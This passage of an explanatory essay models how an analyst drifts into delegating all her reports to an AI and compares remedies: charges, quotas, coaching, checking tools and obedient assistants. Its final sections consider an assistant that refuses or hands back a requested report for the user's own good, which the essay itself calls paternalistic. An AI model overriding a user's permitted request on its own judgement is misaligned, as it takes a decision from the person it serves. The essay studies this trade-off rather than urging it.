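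A report she writes without AI as a test also gives her practice. If she writes one report in ten this way, her average rises from 50 to 53.7, even if nobody looks at the results.

People may need such tests because the change can be gradual. MIT News reports that in the month-long news study, the researchers classified a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance.

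A verbal warning may be less effective than a test. The hints in the 1993 delay games reduced melioration, but most players still fell well short of the best policy. Ainslie's 2010 chapter offers a possible reason. People look for the best overall plan when they are shown numbers, but they go by feel and take the early payoff when the options differ in unstated delays.

The strong hint gave players the direction of the later effect but not its size, so they still had to judge the delays by feel. But numbers do not always help, since showing coin values made almost no difference in the games with crossing curves.

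A better warning might state the analyst's gain and loss on the same scale. At the best share of delegation, the warning would be that another handover saves her 30 today and takes a total of 30 from the next 20 reports. A general reminder that skills fade leaves her weighing a vague future loss against an immediate day off. But writing the more specific warning requires knowing how the gain and loss change with the share she delegates.

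If the message appeared at every handover, she might stop reading it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns of alarm fatigue in people who oversee AI agents. When requests for approval come too often, overseers start approving them without much thought.

Huang and Vishnoi propose that a learner reduce her reliance on the AI faster than usual, for example twice as fast, whenever her own work beats the AI's. In their simulation, more learners then end up with high skill. But the remedy has no effect on learners who are heading for complete delegation and start out worse than the AI, because their own work never beats the AI's. For the same reason, it doesn't help the analyst in the main example, whose work is worse than the AI's every week.

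### Charging for each handover

A charge on delegated reports changes the comparison itself. With a charge of T, the analyst stops delegating more when

40 − 30p − T = 0

A charge of 30 gives p = 1/3, the best share. She needs no foresight to reach it, because the charge stands in for the later loss she ignores.

| Charge per delegated report | Share she settles at | Average if the charge comes back to her | Average if the charge is lost |
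|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 60 | 46.7 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The third column assumes that the firm returns the money as a sum that does not depend on how much she delegates. The last column applies to obstacles such as a long form or a compulsory wait, which take up her time and benefit nobody. An obstacle worth 30 leads her to the best share but leaves her with 53.3, less than the 60 she had before the AI. If such obstacles are the only option, she would do better with no AI.

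The right charge equals the internality at the best share. For the straight lines v_S = b − cp and v_A = a − ep, with g = a − b, the slope of the average is zero where (e − c)p = (g − c)/2. The AI's lead at that share is therefore

g − (e − c)p = (g + c)/2

In the main example this is (40 + 20)/2 = 30. The result does not depend on e, the loss in delegated work. If delegated reports lose value faster, the AI's lead shrinks to the level of the charge just enough sooner to cancel the effect. This is convenient because e is the quantity with the least evidence behind it.

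The charge still depends on c, the loss in her own work, and nobody has measured how that loss varies with the share of work delegated. If c were 40 instead of 20, her best policy would be to delegate nothing, and the right charge would be 40. With a charge of 30, she would still delegate everything and average 50.

The formula also assumes straight lines. In the earlier example where delegation damages an understanding that both kinds of report need, the AI's lead grows from 20 to 30 as she delegates more. At the best share, 0.25, it is 22.5. With a fixed charge of 22.5, she would drift towards writing everything if she delegated less than that share, and towards delegating everything if she delegated more. To keep her at 0.25, the charge would have to rise with her recent delegation, for example as 90 times p.

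Huang and Vishnoi analyze a charge of this kind in their model, where the learner adds λ (lambda) to the AI's error before comparing it with her own. The charge could come from her self-control, a training scheme that rewards practice, or friction that her institution adds. It has the same effect on her choices as making the AI less skilled. With an AI skill of 0.5 and λ at 0.11, she delegates as if the AI's skill were 0.4, and the delegation share at the saddle rises from 33% to 43%. More learners then keep their skill. But the two stable outcomes are still no delegation and complete delegation, so the charge doesn't produce a mixed allocation in this model.

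"The primrose path to complete AI delegation" also considers penalties for AI work that a teacher detects. Detected work incurs an error of 1 − θ_a instead of the smaller (1 − θ_a)², where θ_a is the AI's skill. If the teacher detects a fraction q of the AI work, the penalty adds an average of q × θ_a(1 − θ_a) to its error. With perfect detection, the penalty is 0.25 at a skill of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at 0.95, so it is small when the AI is very good and learners have most reason to use it.

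### Requiring some own work

The firm could instead require the analyst to write two of every three reports herself. In the main example, this quota gives the same 63.3 as the charge. The quota and the charge give different results when the firm misestimates the curves, as the next table shows for an analyst who starts in full practice and gets the charge back.

| Case | No remedy | Charge of 30 | Quota of two in three | Best possible |
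|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 50 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Her own work loses 40 instead of 20 | 50 | 50 | 58.9 | 60 |
| Delegation damages shared understanding | 70 | 80 | 81.1 | 81.25 |
| AI quality rises to 140 | 90 | 90 | 76.7 | 90 |

The quota does well in the first three cases because the average changes slowly near its peak. In the main example, a quota that misses the best share by 0.2 loses only 1.2 points per report. A charge sets the share indirectly, so a small error in the curves can change the share she chooses by a lot.

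The quota fails in the last case, where the AI has improved so much that she should delegate everything. The charge does no harm there, because the AI's lead of 50 is well above 30. A firm that prefers a quota would have to review it whenever the AI improved.

If the firm counts the quota over several months, she can still delegate in her busiest weeks. But she has a reason to cheat, because each time she has to write, she could save 30 by letting the AI do it and signing the result. If she does that, the quota won't preserve her skill.

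### Help that keeps her in practice

The design of the AI can change the curves themselves, which a rule, a charge or a quota leaves as they are. In the fractions experiments, people who asked for hints later did about as well on their own as the control group, while those who asked for answers did worse. MIT News describes a similar pattern in the news study. When the chatbot asked guided questions and gently challenged users who were going wrong, this was associated with better unaided judgement later, though it could slow people down at first. The association does not prove that the questions caused the improvement.

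In another illustrative variation of the main example, the analyst can choose a coached report, in which the AI asks questions and comments on her draft. It is worth 15 less than an ordinary delegated report because it takes more of her time, but she loses only half as much practice. If all her reports are coached, she averages 60 instead of 50.

However, a meliorator would not choose coaching. After months of it, a coached report is worth 60, but an ordinary delegated one would be worth 75 that week. If both are easily available, she takes the ordinary one every time and ends up with reports worth 50. Choosing the kind of help is another primrose path, so coaching works only if somebody makes it the only option or if she has a rule for choosing it.

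*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a system that would track junior staff's progress and give them tasks at the edge of what they can do. The AI would start by doing part of the work or supplying a template, then withdraw its help as they improved. Because the system would choose both the task and the amount of help, junior staff wouldn't have to resist an easier option each time.

### Checking tools

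Better tools for checking delegated work can instead make complete delegation the analyst's best policy. If software catches more of the AI's mistakes, delegated reports depend less on her own skill, and e falls. If e falls from 50 to 30, complete delegation brings 70. That is more than any rule, charge or quota could achieve with the old curves, and she gets it without changing her behaviour.

Such a tool removes the reason for a mixed allocation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* names formal verification of code and mathematical proofs as tasks where an automatic check can largely replace trust. Checking open-ended research still takes expensive human labour or a great deal of trust in whoever does the work. The analyst's report falls between the two. Software can compare her totals with the ledger, but it may not detect that she has left out the figure her manager needed most.

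If the AI or the checker might become unavailable, she still has a reason to practise.

### What an obedient assistant does and does not prevent

The main example works even if the AI behaves well. Each week the analyst asks for a report, and the AI writes it as well as it can. It has no aims of its own and hides nothing from her. An assistant that faithfully serves each request therefore carries out the locally better choice every time, which leads her to complete delegation.

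Obedience does prevent some other harms. An obedient assistant does only the work she gives it, and it stops whenever she wants to write again, although her first reports after that will be poor.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this kind of compliance with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that someone carries out without examining them. According to the paper, the zone for current AI systems covers whatever does not trigger a hard limit. No single weekly report would trigger one, because the harm comes from the whole series of reports.

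The paper recommends more "cognitive friction", meaning that agents should sometimes stop to question a request and overseers should sometimes have to justify a decision. It would add this friction when the stakes or uncertainty are high and let routine tasks through. That is sensible protection against serious errors, but a weekly report is routine, so the analyst would meet hardly any friction as she moved toward complete delegation.

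In the same way, people could gradually lose influence over the economy and other institutions, without any AI seeking power, as machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another. A private rule offers less protection against this. The analyst can keep writing some reports whatever others do, but a firm that keeps people in a role may lose customers to a competitor that uses machines.

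### An assistant that hands work back

An assistant that served the analyst's longer-term interests might sometimes hand a report back for her to write. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests that delegation systems should "perhaps" occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, purely to maintain skill, so that the person in charge can still judge the result. It also suggests that experts stay mentally involved by explaining their judgements in detail or describing beforehand how a piece of work might fail.

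The paper calls the loss from returning reports a minor inefficiency and does not test the proposal. In the main example, returning one report in ten would recover 3.7 of the missing 13.3 points, and returning one in three would recover 10. A little practice therefore helps considerably, but the best result requires the assistant to return two reports in three, each at an immediate loss of 30, which few users would consider minor.

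The assistant would also need to know the person's plans. If the analyst is about to leave her job, or the AI is already good enough that complete delegation is best, returning work only harms her. The assistant could not tell from her past choices whether she had overlooked the loss or accepted it.

If the assistant hands work back to her against her wishes, it paternalistically overrides her choice for her own good. This objection is weaker if the assistant only tells her what she is likely to lose through her habit, or suggests that she write this one herself and does as she asks if she declines. But a suggestion she can dismiss doesn't change her weekly comparison, in which using the AI still comes out better, so to change a meliorator's behaviour the assistant has to refuse her something she wants that week.

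She can avoid most of this conflict by giving the instruction herself. She might tell the assistant to write no more than one report in three and to apply any change to this limit only after a month. In a busy week she would ask for a report that her earlier instruction forbids. The assistant can't decide which instruction to follow just by being obedient, because she gave both. If the latest one always wins, her limit has no effect. If the earlier one wins for a month, the assistant is holding her to a choice she made when she was comparing whole years.
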